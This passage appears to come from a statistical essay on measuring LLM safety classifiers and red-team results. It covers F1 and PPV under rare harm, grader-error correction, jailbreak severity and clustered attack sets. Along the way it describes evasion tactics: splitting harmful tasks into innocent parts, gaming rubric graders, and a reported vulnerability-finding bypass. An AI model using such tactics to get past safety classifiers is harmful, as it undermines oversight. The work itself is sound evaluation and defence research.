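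A change in prevalence can also reverse the ranking of two guards by F1. Suppose guard A catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones, while guard B catches 75% and flags 1%. In a balanced test set, A has an F1 of 92 and B has 85. When 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, A has an F1 of 0.4 and B has 1.5, because nearly all the errors are false positives. The guard with the best F1 on a benchmark therefore may not have the best F1 in deployment.

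An F1 score alone doesn't show why a guard does worse on one benchmark than on another. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) also reports sensitivity and PPV, the two components of F1, for its ARBITER guards. In one result on the WildGuardMix benchmark, sensitivity is 86%, PPV is 92% and F1 is 89. In one result on ToxicChat, a set of prompts to a chatbot, sensitivity is similar at 88%, but PPV is 56% and F1 is 69. The lower PPV could reflect fewer harmful prompts, more false alarms per harmless prompt, or both.

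Published averages can also combine different operating points. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode blocks controversial content and its loose mode allows it, so switching modes is much like changing the decision threshold. The largest model's average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. Its average is 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, both slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The Qwen team marks the 90.0 as a best-mode average and argues that the benchmarks follow inconsistent safety policies, which is a fair reason to show both modes. But a deployed classifier has to use one mode for all its traffic, because that traffic isn't labelled by benchmark. *Exstill* (2026), a comparison published in November, also uses the best mode.

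Many of the gaps between guards are too small to mean much. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its LLaDA-Guard has the best overall F1 at 84.91, ahead of WildGuard at 84.83, NemoGuard at 83.23 and Qwen3Guard at 82.75. If such a score came from a single test with 10,000 relevant cases, its 95% interval would extend about 0.6 points on either side, and the 0.08-point lead would amount to roughly 12 cases. Running every guard on the same prompts makes comparisons more precise, as with the paired refusals discussed earlier, but we would need the counts of disagreements to tell whether so small a lead is real. In *Exstill*, by contrast, Llama Guard 4 trails a much smaller guard by 13 to 15 points in English, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance in a test of reasonable size.

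Some developers report a measure of false alarms alongside F1. *TWGuard* (2026) includes the false positive rate because its developers found in deployment that false positives annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. Readers can use that rate and sensitivity to recalculate PPV and F1 for traffic with a different proportion of unsafe content.

### Objections to F1 and the best case for it

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and only F1 failed both of their main criteria. First, it is improper, like the other classification measures, but this matters little for a classifier whose scores nobody reads as probabilities. Second, it mixes statistical performance with the value of decisions without properly accounting for the consequences of errors, and this objection applies fully to such a classifier.

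The problem is that F1 has a built-in exchange rate between catches and false alarms. Because 2TP + FP + FN is the number of flagged cases plus the number of harmful cases,

F1 = 2TP / (flagged cases + harmful cases)

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold just enough to flag one more conversation, which has a probability *q* of being harmful. On average, the numerator of F1 rises by 2*q* and the denominator by 1, so F1 improves only if *q* is more than half the current F1. The same classifier has an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced set and 0.27 on real traffic. On the balanced set, the extra conversation has to be at least about 49% likely to be harmful, which means accepting roughly one false alarm per extra catch. On real traffic, the limit is about 14%, or roughly six false alarms per extra catch. Tuning for F1 therefore makes the weight given to a miss, relative to a false alarm, depend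 on the proportion of harmful conversations in the data.

For example, suppose a developer could replace the running example's classifier with one that catches only 50 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million but raises only 100 false alarms. F1 would rise from 0.27 to 0.40. The original classifier catches 45 more harmful conversations but raises 400 more false alarms, or about 9 for each extra catch. Anyone who thinks stopping a request for help with a biological weapon is worth interrupting 9 harmless conversations should keep the original, even though its F1 is lower.

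Van Calster and colleagues also object that F1 ignores true negatives, is hard to interpret, and changes if the labels are switched. In the running example, making "harmless" the class of interest would raise the same classifier's F1 from 0.27 to 0.9997. The transformation to *J* partly addresses the complaint about interpretation, since *J* is the share of relevant cases that the classifier gets right. It doesn't remove the exchange rate, because *J* always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1. Powers (2015), a critic from within machine learning, argues in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that F1 is "based on a mistake" and unsuitable for most uses.

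The best argument for F1 is that it ignores true negatives, which is sometimes appropriate. Hand and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where a huge number of legitimate transactions may pass unflagged. Takahashi and colleagues add that when the outcome is rare, a poor classifier can have excellent specificity and accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues object to F1 only for clinical decisions and make no claim about tasks where true negatives are not well defined, such as finding lesions in an image.

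Screening chatbot traffic is more like fraud detection than diagnosis. Almost all conversations are ordinary, and their number depends partly on whether the developer counts queries or whole conversations. On real traffic, a reader can tell that something is wrong from the running example's F1 of 0.27, but not from its accuracy of 0.9995. F1 is also reasonable for roughly comparing guards on the same test set if misses and false alarms matter about equally there.

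But reporting PPV and sensitivity separately reveals the same problem and shows which of the two is low. Estimating them also takes far fewer conversations. To measure F1 directly on random traffic, the auditor would have to search about 758,000 conversations for roughly four misses. The auditor could instead estimate PPV and sensitivity, each with an interval 0.1 wide, by labelling 206 flags and running the classifier on 73 collected harmful cases. F1 could then be calculated from those two estimates.

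## When harm is not a yes-or-no outcome

The clinical formulas assume that each case either has the outcome or does not, and that the tester knows for certain which is true. This assumption is nearly true when the outcome is a patient's death, but much less true for a request for help with hacking, which can be more or less harmful and may be one small part of a larger project. The label also often comes from a language model, which makes mistakes.

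### Grades of harm and the safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block them all. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Security professionals do this routinely, but criminals use the same techniques without permission. Anthropic blocks penetration testing until it can limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, favour defence. Many of these requests pass, but a large fraction fall within the safety margin. Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass. Anthropic's diagram of its biology classifiers has similar bands.

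Suppose 10,000 cybersecurity requests divide as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Class | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Benign use | 8,000 | 80 (1%) |
| Low-risk dual use | 1,500 | 600 (40%) |
| High-risk dual use | 400 | 380 (95%) |
| Prohibited use | 100 | 99 (99%) |

The classifier's error rates depend on where the auditor draws the line between harmful and harmless.

| Counted as harmful | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
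|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited only | 99% | 10.7% | 9% |
| Prohibited and high-risk | 96% | 7.2% | 41% |
| Everything except benign | 54% | 1.0% | 93% |
| Prohibited and high-risk, with low-risk left out of the test | 96% | 1.0% | 86% |

The last row looks best because it leaves out the ambiguous cases. A tester who collects only clear examples of harmful and harmless requests will get a result like this without intending to.

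Where the line is drawn also determines whether a larger safety margin looks like an improvement. If the classifier blocked 80% of low-risk requests instead of 40%, the false positive rate in the second row would rise to 13.5%, while the sensitivity in the third row would rise to 84%. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the block rate for each class. The rate for low-risk requests mostly reflects policy, while the rate for benign requests is closer to a measure of error. Estimating each of these two rates to within 20% of its value takes about 144 low-risk requests and about 9,500 benign ones.

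Some requests can't be labelled from their text alone. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorization. If 360 of the 400 high-risk requests came from authorized testers and the auditor counted those as harmless, the false positive rate in the second row would be 10.4% instead of 7.2%. Someone labelling the transcripts could not tell which 360 they were, and a larger test set would not help.

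Labels can also change over time. Anthropic wants to block searches for vulnerabilities only when other widely available models couldn't easily find them. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government put export controls on the model after learning of this. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and called the behavior borderline. An auditor could reasonably have counted the bypass as either a miss or harmless.

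### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. Reviewers add up the scores and may then raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

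Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Labels in a test set that uses this scale therefore need dates.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic gives no exact multiplier, but if the multiplier were five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would outweigh 100 at CJS-1.

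Weighting a classifier's misses in this way would greatly increase the sample size. Suppose 80% of misses have a weight of 1, 15% a weight of 5, 4% a weight of 25, and 1% a weight of 125. When misses are rare, the number needed for a given relative precision grows by

(mean of *w*²) / (mean of *w*)² = 185.8 / 3.8² ≈ 13

where *w* is the weight. Estimating the total harm to within 50% would take about 200 observed misses instead of 15. Only about two of those 200 would be of the most serious kind, which is too few for the usual interval to be reliable. Reporting each level separately is safer than relying on a weighted total.

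### Messages, conversations and campaigns

Cunningham and colleagues give each whole exchange a single label and count flags per query. An auditor could instead count single messages, conversations, accounts, or campaigns in which someone pursues one goal over many conversations.

Labeling whole campaigns instead of individual messages can reverse a label. Sharma and colleagues report that some of their red-teamers split harmful tasks into parts that each looked innocent. If an attacker gets ten such messages past the classifier, an auditor who labels messages may count ten true negatives, while one who labels campaigns counts one false negative.

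Even when every exchange is plainly harmful, sensitivity per exchange is a poor guide to how many attackers succeed. Suppose 100 attackers each seek ten answers, and the classifier misses 50 of the 1,000 exchanges, for a sensitivity of 0.95. The misses might be spread across 50 attackers, who would each get one answer, or confined to five, who would each get all ten. If one answer counts as success, the success rate is 50% in the first case and 5% in the second. If success requires all ten answers, the rates are 0% and 5%.

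Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. They assume the steps are independent, so the chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process is 0.6%. If a technique that works for one step works for all of them, the chance is 60%.

The number of attempts matters too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that an "attack success rate" is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. In one published comparison they examine, a method that scored 89% had 392 tries at each goal, while a method that scored 31% had one. A method with a 1% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

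Chouldechova and colleagues also ran 160 supposedly harmful prompts against a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. With 50 tries per prompt and a setting that makes replies more random, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. A reported success rate should therefore include the number of tries per prompt.

### Rubric grading and high-risk vulnerabilities

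Anthropic's testers judge a reply by comparing it with what a model without safeguards would write. In the method Sharma and colleagues describe, a language model reads five unguarded answers to the same question, lists the key topics in each, and merges the lists into a rubric. A language-model grader then counts how many of those topics the reply covers. If the reply is in code or another language, a model first rewrites it in plain English.

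An unguarded answer typically covers about two-thirds of the rubric, or 8 of 12 topics. In Sharma and colleagues' bug bounty, which paid people to break the system, a reply counted as harmful if it got at least half the unguarded score, or 4 topics in this example. In the automated tests, a reply needed only a quarter of the unguarded score, or 2 topics, but a further model check also had to confirm that it answered the question.

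The cutoff for how detailed an answer must be to count can change the conclusion. When Sharma and colleagues required at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, nine of the 113 bug bounty reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions. When they required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

For their own red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues kept the half-score cutoff. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions. The strictest standard was a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to all eight. They also paid a bonus for each "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the unguarded score.

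A count with two cutoffs is very sensitive to small changes in the first. If an attack had an independent 50% chance of passing on each of the eight questions, it would qualify as high-risk about 14% of the time. If a slightly stricter rubric lowered that chance to 40%, the figure would fall to about 5%.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people score replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. The scores measure compliance, so malicious code that wouldn't run can still count as harmful. A rubric of technical topics is closer to measuring how useful a reply would be to an attacker, but it can also be gamed. The most successful red-teamers in Sharma and colleagues' bounty mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long replies that happened to mention many of the rubric's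 topics. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring replies were much less helpful than their scores suggest.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader has its own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose attacks truly succeed 0.5% of the time, and the grader recognizes 90% of successes (Se = 0.90) and 99% of failures (Sp = 0.99). The apparent success rate is

*p* = 0.90 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.0145

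or about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. About seven in ten apparent successes are really failures. A test with 100,000 attacks would give a 95% interval of 1.37% to 1.52%, which is very narrow and excludes the right answer. More attacks would only narrow it further.

The tester can reduce the error by counting every blocked attack as failed without grading it. If only a tenth of the attacks got a reply and the grader was equally accurate on those, the apparent rate would be about 0.55%. But the grader may well be less accurate on them, since blocked attacks and plain refusals are the easiest to grade.

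The standard correction comes from the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. Solving the equation above for the true rate θ gives

θ = ( *p* + Sp − 1 ) / ( Se + Sp − 1 )

In the example, this is 0.00445 / 0.89, or 0.5%. If the grader is no better than chance, Se + Sp equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a test gives no information about the true rate.

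The corrected estimate is less precise than the raw one. If the model grades *n* replies, and people have labelled *m₀* harmless and *m₁* harmful replies to measure the grader's errors, the variance is

Var(θ) = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m₀* + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m₁* ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

If the grader's error rates are known exactly, only the first term in the brackets remains. Its denominator, 0.89², raises the variance by 26%. Its numerator is also larger than with a perfect grader, because *p* is 1.4% instead of 0.5%. Together, these two effects multiply the required sample by 3.6, so estimating the true success rate to within 50% of its value takes about 11,100 attacks instead of 3,100.

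The denominator matters much more when the grader is bad. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four safety graders on a balanced set of replies, and they were right only about 57% of the time. That accuracy implies Se + Sp − 1 = 0.14, which would multiply the variance by about 51. However, these replies were unusually hard to grade because another grader had already marked all of them as harmful. Graders should do much better on ordinary replies, many of which are plain refusals.

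### What human labels can fix

In practice, the tester has to estimate the grader's specificity from human labels, and a small error in that estimate matters a great deal. If people label 200 harmless replies, the grader wrongly marks two of them as successes on average, but the number varies from sample to sample.

| Grader's false successes in 200 | Chance | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
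| 0 | 13% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 3 or more | 32% | Below zero, so reported as 0% |

These figures assume a huge test set and a known grader sensitivity, so the scatter comes entirely from the 200 labels. Setting negative estimates to zero is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, does this whenever the apparent rate is below 3.2%, the grader's estimated false positive rate. That estimate comes from 3 errors in 94 human-labelled cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.0%. The study accounts for this uncertainty by resampling the grader's error rates when it calculates its intervals.

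*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own confidence interval performs poorly, and that the other frequentist intervals it compares are calculated as if the test's error rates were known exactly. Lee and colleagues use a later method that allows for uncertainty in those rates and adds a few imaginary cases to each count, as the Agresti–Coull interval does.

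Estimating a 0.5% success rate to within 50% of its true value would take about 7,600 human-labelled harmless replies, even if the grader scored an unlimited number of attacks. Without the grader, people could get the same precision by labelling 3,100 randomly chosen replies. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader would have to be about 99.5% accurate on both successes and failures before calibrating it beat human labelling at this success rate. The required accuracy is lower when about half the replies are successes, but even so, none of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

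When successes are rare, it is much more efficient to have people read every reply that the grader marks as a success. In 3,500 attacks, the grader would mark about 51 replies, of which about 16 would be real successes. The grader's sensitivity can be estimated from 100 other replies already known to be harmful. If it is 0.90, dividing 16 by 0.90 gives about 18 successes, a rate of 0.5%, to within roughly 50% of that estimate. This takes about 150 human labels instead of 3,100.

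*A Coin Flip for Safety* makes a similar correction when it multiplies apparent success rates by the grader's PPV. It doesn't divide by the grader's sensitivity, so in this example it would give 0.45%. The correction can still be large. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled replies as harmful, about 22%, although a grader had marked all of them as harmful. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

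The weak point of this shortcut is the grader's sensitivity. If the grader recognized only 45% of the harmful replies from a new kind of attack, the true success rate would be 1%, but the tester would still report 0.5%. The tester could check for this by reading a random sample of the replies that the grader passed, but that would take a lot of work. Finding no successes among 600 would show only that fewer than 0.5% of the passed replies were harmful.

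Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about how the grader's errors on other data carry over to the test. People label a random subsample of the test, and the tester adjusts the grader's overall rate by the average difference between the human and machine labels in that subsample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in simulations that a refined version, PPI++, performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when graders were poor. In the worked example, it would modestly reduce the number of human labels, from 3,100 to about 2,200.

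Human labels have errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a check of 90 of its hired labellers' assignments, which agreed with 95% of the labels. If labellers wrongly called 5% of harmless replies harmful, they would be far too inaccurate to measure a 0.5% success rate directly. It is practical for two experts to read each of 51 apparent successes, but it may not be for 3,100 replies.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces epidemiological methods for cases where no test is fully reliable. The simplest methods assume that different tests make independent errors, but the errors of language-model graders don't seem to be independent. On some kinds of request, the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

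### Errors that differ between systems

If a tester only wants to know which of two systems is safer, the grader's errors cancel out when the grader is equally accurate on both. Suppose instead that two systems each have a true success rate of 0.5%, but the grader's specificity is 0.99 on one and 0.98 on the other, perhaps because the second writes longer refusals. The apparent rates would be 1.4% and 2.4%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful reply, but rarely did so with other models.

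Lee and colleagues argue that one set of human labels can serve several test sets, because the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of successes changes. This is right as long as the grader's error rates stay the same, and they acknowledge that differences in length or style could change those rates. Fiedler found that, on biology exam questions, the same grader's Se + Sp − 1 was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using one calibration for both models there could make the wrong model appear better with high confidence. A tester comparing an old safety classifier with a new one should therefore have people label replies that got past each classifier.

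Grading errors distort results even more when an auditor uses a grader to find harmful conversations in ordinary traffic. In the running example, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would label about 10,090 conversations as harmful, nearly all of them wrongly. If the grader and the classifier made independent errors, the classifier would flag about 90 of those 10,090, and its sensitivity would appear to be 0.9% when it is actually 95%. If the two tended to miss the same harmful conversations, the classifier could look better than it is.

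### Fixing the definition in advance

Arguably, the clinical formulas still apply when harm is a matter of degree. An auditor can define harm before the test, apply that definition to every case, and estimate a valid proportion. Clinicians also group outcomes of different severity, as in the COVID-19 model, where "deterioration" includes ventilation, critical care and death. If one definition seems arbitrary, the auditor can report results for several.

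This handles graded harm well and stops anyone from choosing the cutoff after seeing the results. The number of attacks needed depends mostly on the strictest definition, because the rarest successes take the most attacks to measure. The table uses invented success rates, assumes perfect grading, and aims for an interval within 50% of each rate. The last column uses wider intervals so that all three contain their true rates at least 95% of the time.

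| A reply counts as harmful at | Success rate | Attacks needed for this definition alone | Attacks needed when reporting all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the unguarded score | 1% | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Half | 0.5% | 3,100 | 4,600 |
| Three-quarters | 0.1% | 15,400 | 22,900 |

The auditor can use one set of 22,900 attacks for all three definitions. That is still more than seven times as many as a test of the half-score definition alone would need.

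Correcting a grader's errors is harder when it assigns several grades than when it gives yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues extend the Rogan–Gladen formula by replacing its two error rates with a table of how often the grader gives each grade to replies that deserve a different one. Five grades require 20 error rates instead of two, and the tester needs enough human labels at every grade to estimate them. In their simulation with six grades, the grader used the middle grades too often and put only about 40 of 1,000 items in the lowest grade, where 50 belonged. The correction raised the estimate to 54 but doubled its standard error. A grader with the same bias would undercount the most harmful replies.

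If the auditor published the number of replies at each grade, along with the human labels used to check the grader, readers could apply a definition of harm other than the auditor's. They would still need information from outside the transcript to settle questions about authorization or about what other models can already do.

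## Related prompts and the effective sample size

Every formula so far assumes the test cases are independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, the result on one case does not help predict the result on another. Attack sets rarely meet this assumption. Testers often write a few jailbreak templates and put many requests through each, or start from a few harmful questions and disguise each one in hundreds of ways. If a classifier misses one disguised version of a question, it will probably miss others. Prompts by the same author also tend to be alike, because a red-teamer who finds a trick that works will reuse it.

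Cases that share a template, a question or an author form a cluster. A test set made of large clusters contains less information than its number of cases suggests, so the usual confidence intervals are too narrow.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same cluster. It is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Clustering doesn't change the effective sample size if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all the cases in a cluster give the same result, so each cluster counts as one case.

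Suppose a test has *n* cases in clusters of *m*, and each result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). With independent cases, the variance of the total number of successes would be *np*(1 − *p*). But each case also has a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) with each of its *m* − 1 cluster-mates, which adds *n*(*m* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the sum by *n*² gives the variance of the estimated rate:

Var = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

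The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Small correlations within clusters matter when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 71% smaller than the actual sample size.

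### 5,681 attempts on ten questions

Sharma and colleagues built their 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts by combining "primitives", such as known jailbreak strategies, ciphers and translations, and applying them to ten questions about chemical weapons. They calculated their error bars as if the attempts were independent. If that were so, a success rate of about 5% would have a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points.

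If the attempts are split equally, each question has about 568. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 567.1 × 0.1, or 57.7. The effective sample size is then about 98 and the margin about 4.3 points.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Margin for a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,681 | 0.6 points |
| 0.01 | 852 | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 194 | 3.1 points |
| 0.1 | 98 | 4.3 points |

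A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, since it is roughly what you'd get if attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on eight of the questions and 19% on the other two. The separate bug bounty used a different set of ten questions, of which the hardest was answered in 4 reports and the easiest in over 30. If the counts for the other eight were spread evenly between those two values, the correlation would be roughly 0.05.

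The correction doesn't change the main finding that the classifiers reduce successful attacks. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 5% with them, a difference larger than any reasonable margin of error. But at a correlation of 0.1, the test can't establish that the system would stop 95% of attacks on other chemical-weapons questions.

An attacker trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to many questions besides the ten in the set, so the result has to generalize to other questions, and differences between questions add to its uncertainty. If only these ten questions mattered, those differences would add nothing, and the narrow margin would be closer to right.

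The narrow margin also ignores the primitives that attempts share. An attempt belongs to one cluster by question and another by type of attack, and if the two effects simply add up, the design effect is

1 + (*m_q* − 1)ρ*_q* + (*m_a* − 1)ρ*_a*

where *q* stands for questions and *a* for attack families. If the 5,681 attempts came from 20 equal families, and both correlations were 0.1, the effective sample size would fall from 98 to 66.

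*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discounts similar jailbreaks by comparing the primitives they are built from. The similarity of two jailbreaks is the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every jailbreak in the pool uses. With equal weights, 100 jailbreaks that each had a similarity of 0.2 to all the others would count as about 5. This discount is a useful warning about near-duplicates, but it doesn't measure how correlated the jailbreaks' results are. Two jailbreaks could share most of their primitives and still succeed on different requests.

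### More questions or more variants

As the number of variants per question grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by the correlation ρ. With ten questions and a ρ of 0.1, it cannot exceed 100.

| Questions | Attempts per question | Total attempts | Effective sample size | Margin for a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 568 | 5,681 | 98 | 4.3 points |
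| 10 | 1,136 | 11,362 | 99 | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 284 | 5,681 | 194 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 1.9 points |

Doubling the number of variants barely increases the effective sample size, while 1,000 attempts on 100 questions give an effective sample size over five times that of 5,681 attempts on ten. Likewise, adding a new attack family helps more than rewording an existing attack again.

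A new question costs more than another attempt on an existing one, because an expert has to write it and check that it is really harmful. If it costs *c* times as much, the cheapest design for a given precision uses √( *c*(1 − ρ)/ρ ) attempts per question. With *c* = 50 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 21. Using 568 attempts per question would make sense only if a new question cost as much as 36,000 attempts.

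In the earlier example, estimating a sensitivity of 0.95 with an interval 0.04 wide required 457 independent harmful cases. If the tester writes ten variants of each request, and results for variants of the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The tester then needs about 870 cases, or ten variants of each of 87 requests. With only ten requests, no number of variants would give an interval that narrow.

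Related conversations from the same user are less of a problem in ordinary traffic, because a simple random sample from a large service will rarely include many from one person. Clustering matters if the auditor samples users and then takes all of their conversations. With 100 conversations per user and a within-user correlation of only 0.01, the auditor would need about 382,000 harmless conversations to estimate the false positive rate, instead of 192,000.

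### Clustered standard errors and measured correlations

Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of clustering from the test results without a separate value of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for language-model evaluations. The tester subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total:

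SE² = (1/*n*²) × Σ (cluster total)²

The standard error grows when errors in the same cluster go in the same direction, because they add up instead of mostly cancelling. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for calculating this standard error.

Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. If we treat the clusters as equal in size, we can convert the ratios into approximate correlations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated correlations directly on two other tests.

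| Test | What the cases in a cluster share | Approximate ρ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, mathematics | A problem template | 0.74 | Qiu |
| DROP, reading | A passage | 0.5 | Miller |
| MGSM, mathematics | A question, in ten languages | 0.3 | Miller |
| RACE-H, reading | A passage | 0.09 | Miller |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | A code repository | 0.03 | Qiu |

These tests measure ability, so they are only a rough guide to attacks on a classifier. A correlation of 0.74 is unlikely when 5% of attacks succeed, because the attacks based on almost every question would have to succeed either nearly always or nearly never. Still, template variants are a common way to build attack sets, and they had the highest correlation of the five.

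Qiu also measured this effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true value only 51% of the time.

### Standard errors from ten clusters

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. With ten questions, the tester has only ten success rates to judge how much questions vary. Even if those rates were normally distributed, a margin that should be 4.3 points could easily come out between 2.4 and 6.3. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the *t* distribution's value for ten clusters, allows for this uncertainty and widens the margin to about 5 points.

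Success rates on harmful questions are probably far from normally distributed, though. Suppose attacks succeed 19% of the time on a fifth of all possible questions and 1.5% of the time on the rest, so the true rate is 5%. About one in nine random sets of ten questions would contain none from the more vulnerable fifth. A tester with such a set would report about 1.5%, with a margin of a few tenths of a point, and no formula applied to those ten questions could reveal the mistake.

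In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with clustered questions. Intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate too rarely, even when adjusted for clustering. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage across sample sizes.

That model had an advantage because its prior assumptions matched the way the data were generated. An auditor would also need to change its prior for *d*, which measures how similar the clusters are. The model sets ρ equal to 1/(*d* + 1), and this prior gives only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1, which would make the intervals for many attack sets too wide.

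### Sample sizes for F1 with clustered data

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends clustered standard errors to any smooth measure based on the two-by-two table, including sensitivity, specificity and F1. The method adds up the four counts within each cluster, estimates how the totals vary between clusters, and uses the delta method to convert this variation into a standard error.

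They first tested it on simulated data with 50, 100 or 200 clusters of 100 to 300 cases. When all the cases in a cluster were strongly correlated, ordinary 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 20% to 33% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for intervals that accounted for clustering.

A second simulation tested the sample size formula. The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.85, each cluster had 100 cases, and the aim was to show that F1 was above 0.80. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated studies that succeeded.

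| Target power | Cases | Clusters | Power achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,100 | 71 | 80.2% |
| 90% | 9,800 | 98 | 90.3% |

The formula was accurate, but under favorable conditions. With a true F1 of about 0.82, roughly 2,900 independent cases would have been enough, so the design effect was only about 2.5. It was small because the clusters differed only in how common positive cases were. The classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity in every cluster, whereas attack families differ mainly in how often they get past the classifier.

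The clustered intervals for F1 are less reliable when the outcome is rare. With 1% prevalence and strong correlation, they contained the true value only 41% to 47% of the time with 25 clusters, and about 80% of the time even with 200. An auditor measuring F1 on clustered traffic shouldn't rely on this method, because harmful conversations may be much rarer than 1%.

### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

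To estimate ρ before the main test, the tester runs several attempts on each of a number of questions and compares the variation between questions with the variation within them. For *k* questions with *m* attempts each, let *pᵢ* be the success rate on question *i* and *p̄* the overall rate:

*B* = *m* Σ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² / (*k* − 1)

*W* = *m* Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / ( *k*(*m* − 1) )

ρ ≈ (*B* − *W*) / ( *B* + (*m* − 1)*W* )

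Suppose a pilot has 15 questions with 20 attempts each. Nine questions yield no successes, three yield one each, and the other three yield two, four and six. Then *B* is 0.157, *W* is 0.042 and ρ is about 0.12. If the worst question had yielded two successes instead of six, the estimate of ρ would have been 0.05. In a test with 568 attempts per question, the design effect would be about 69 using the first estimate and about 28 using the second.

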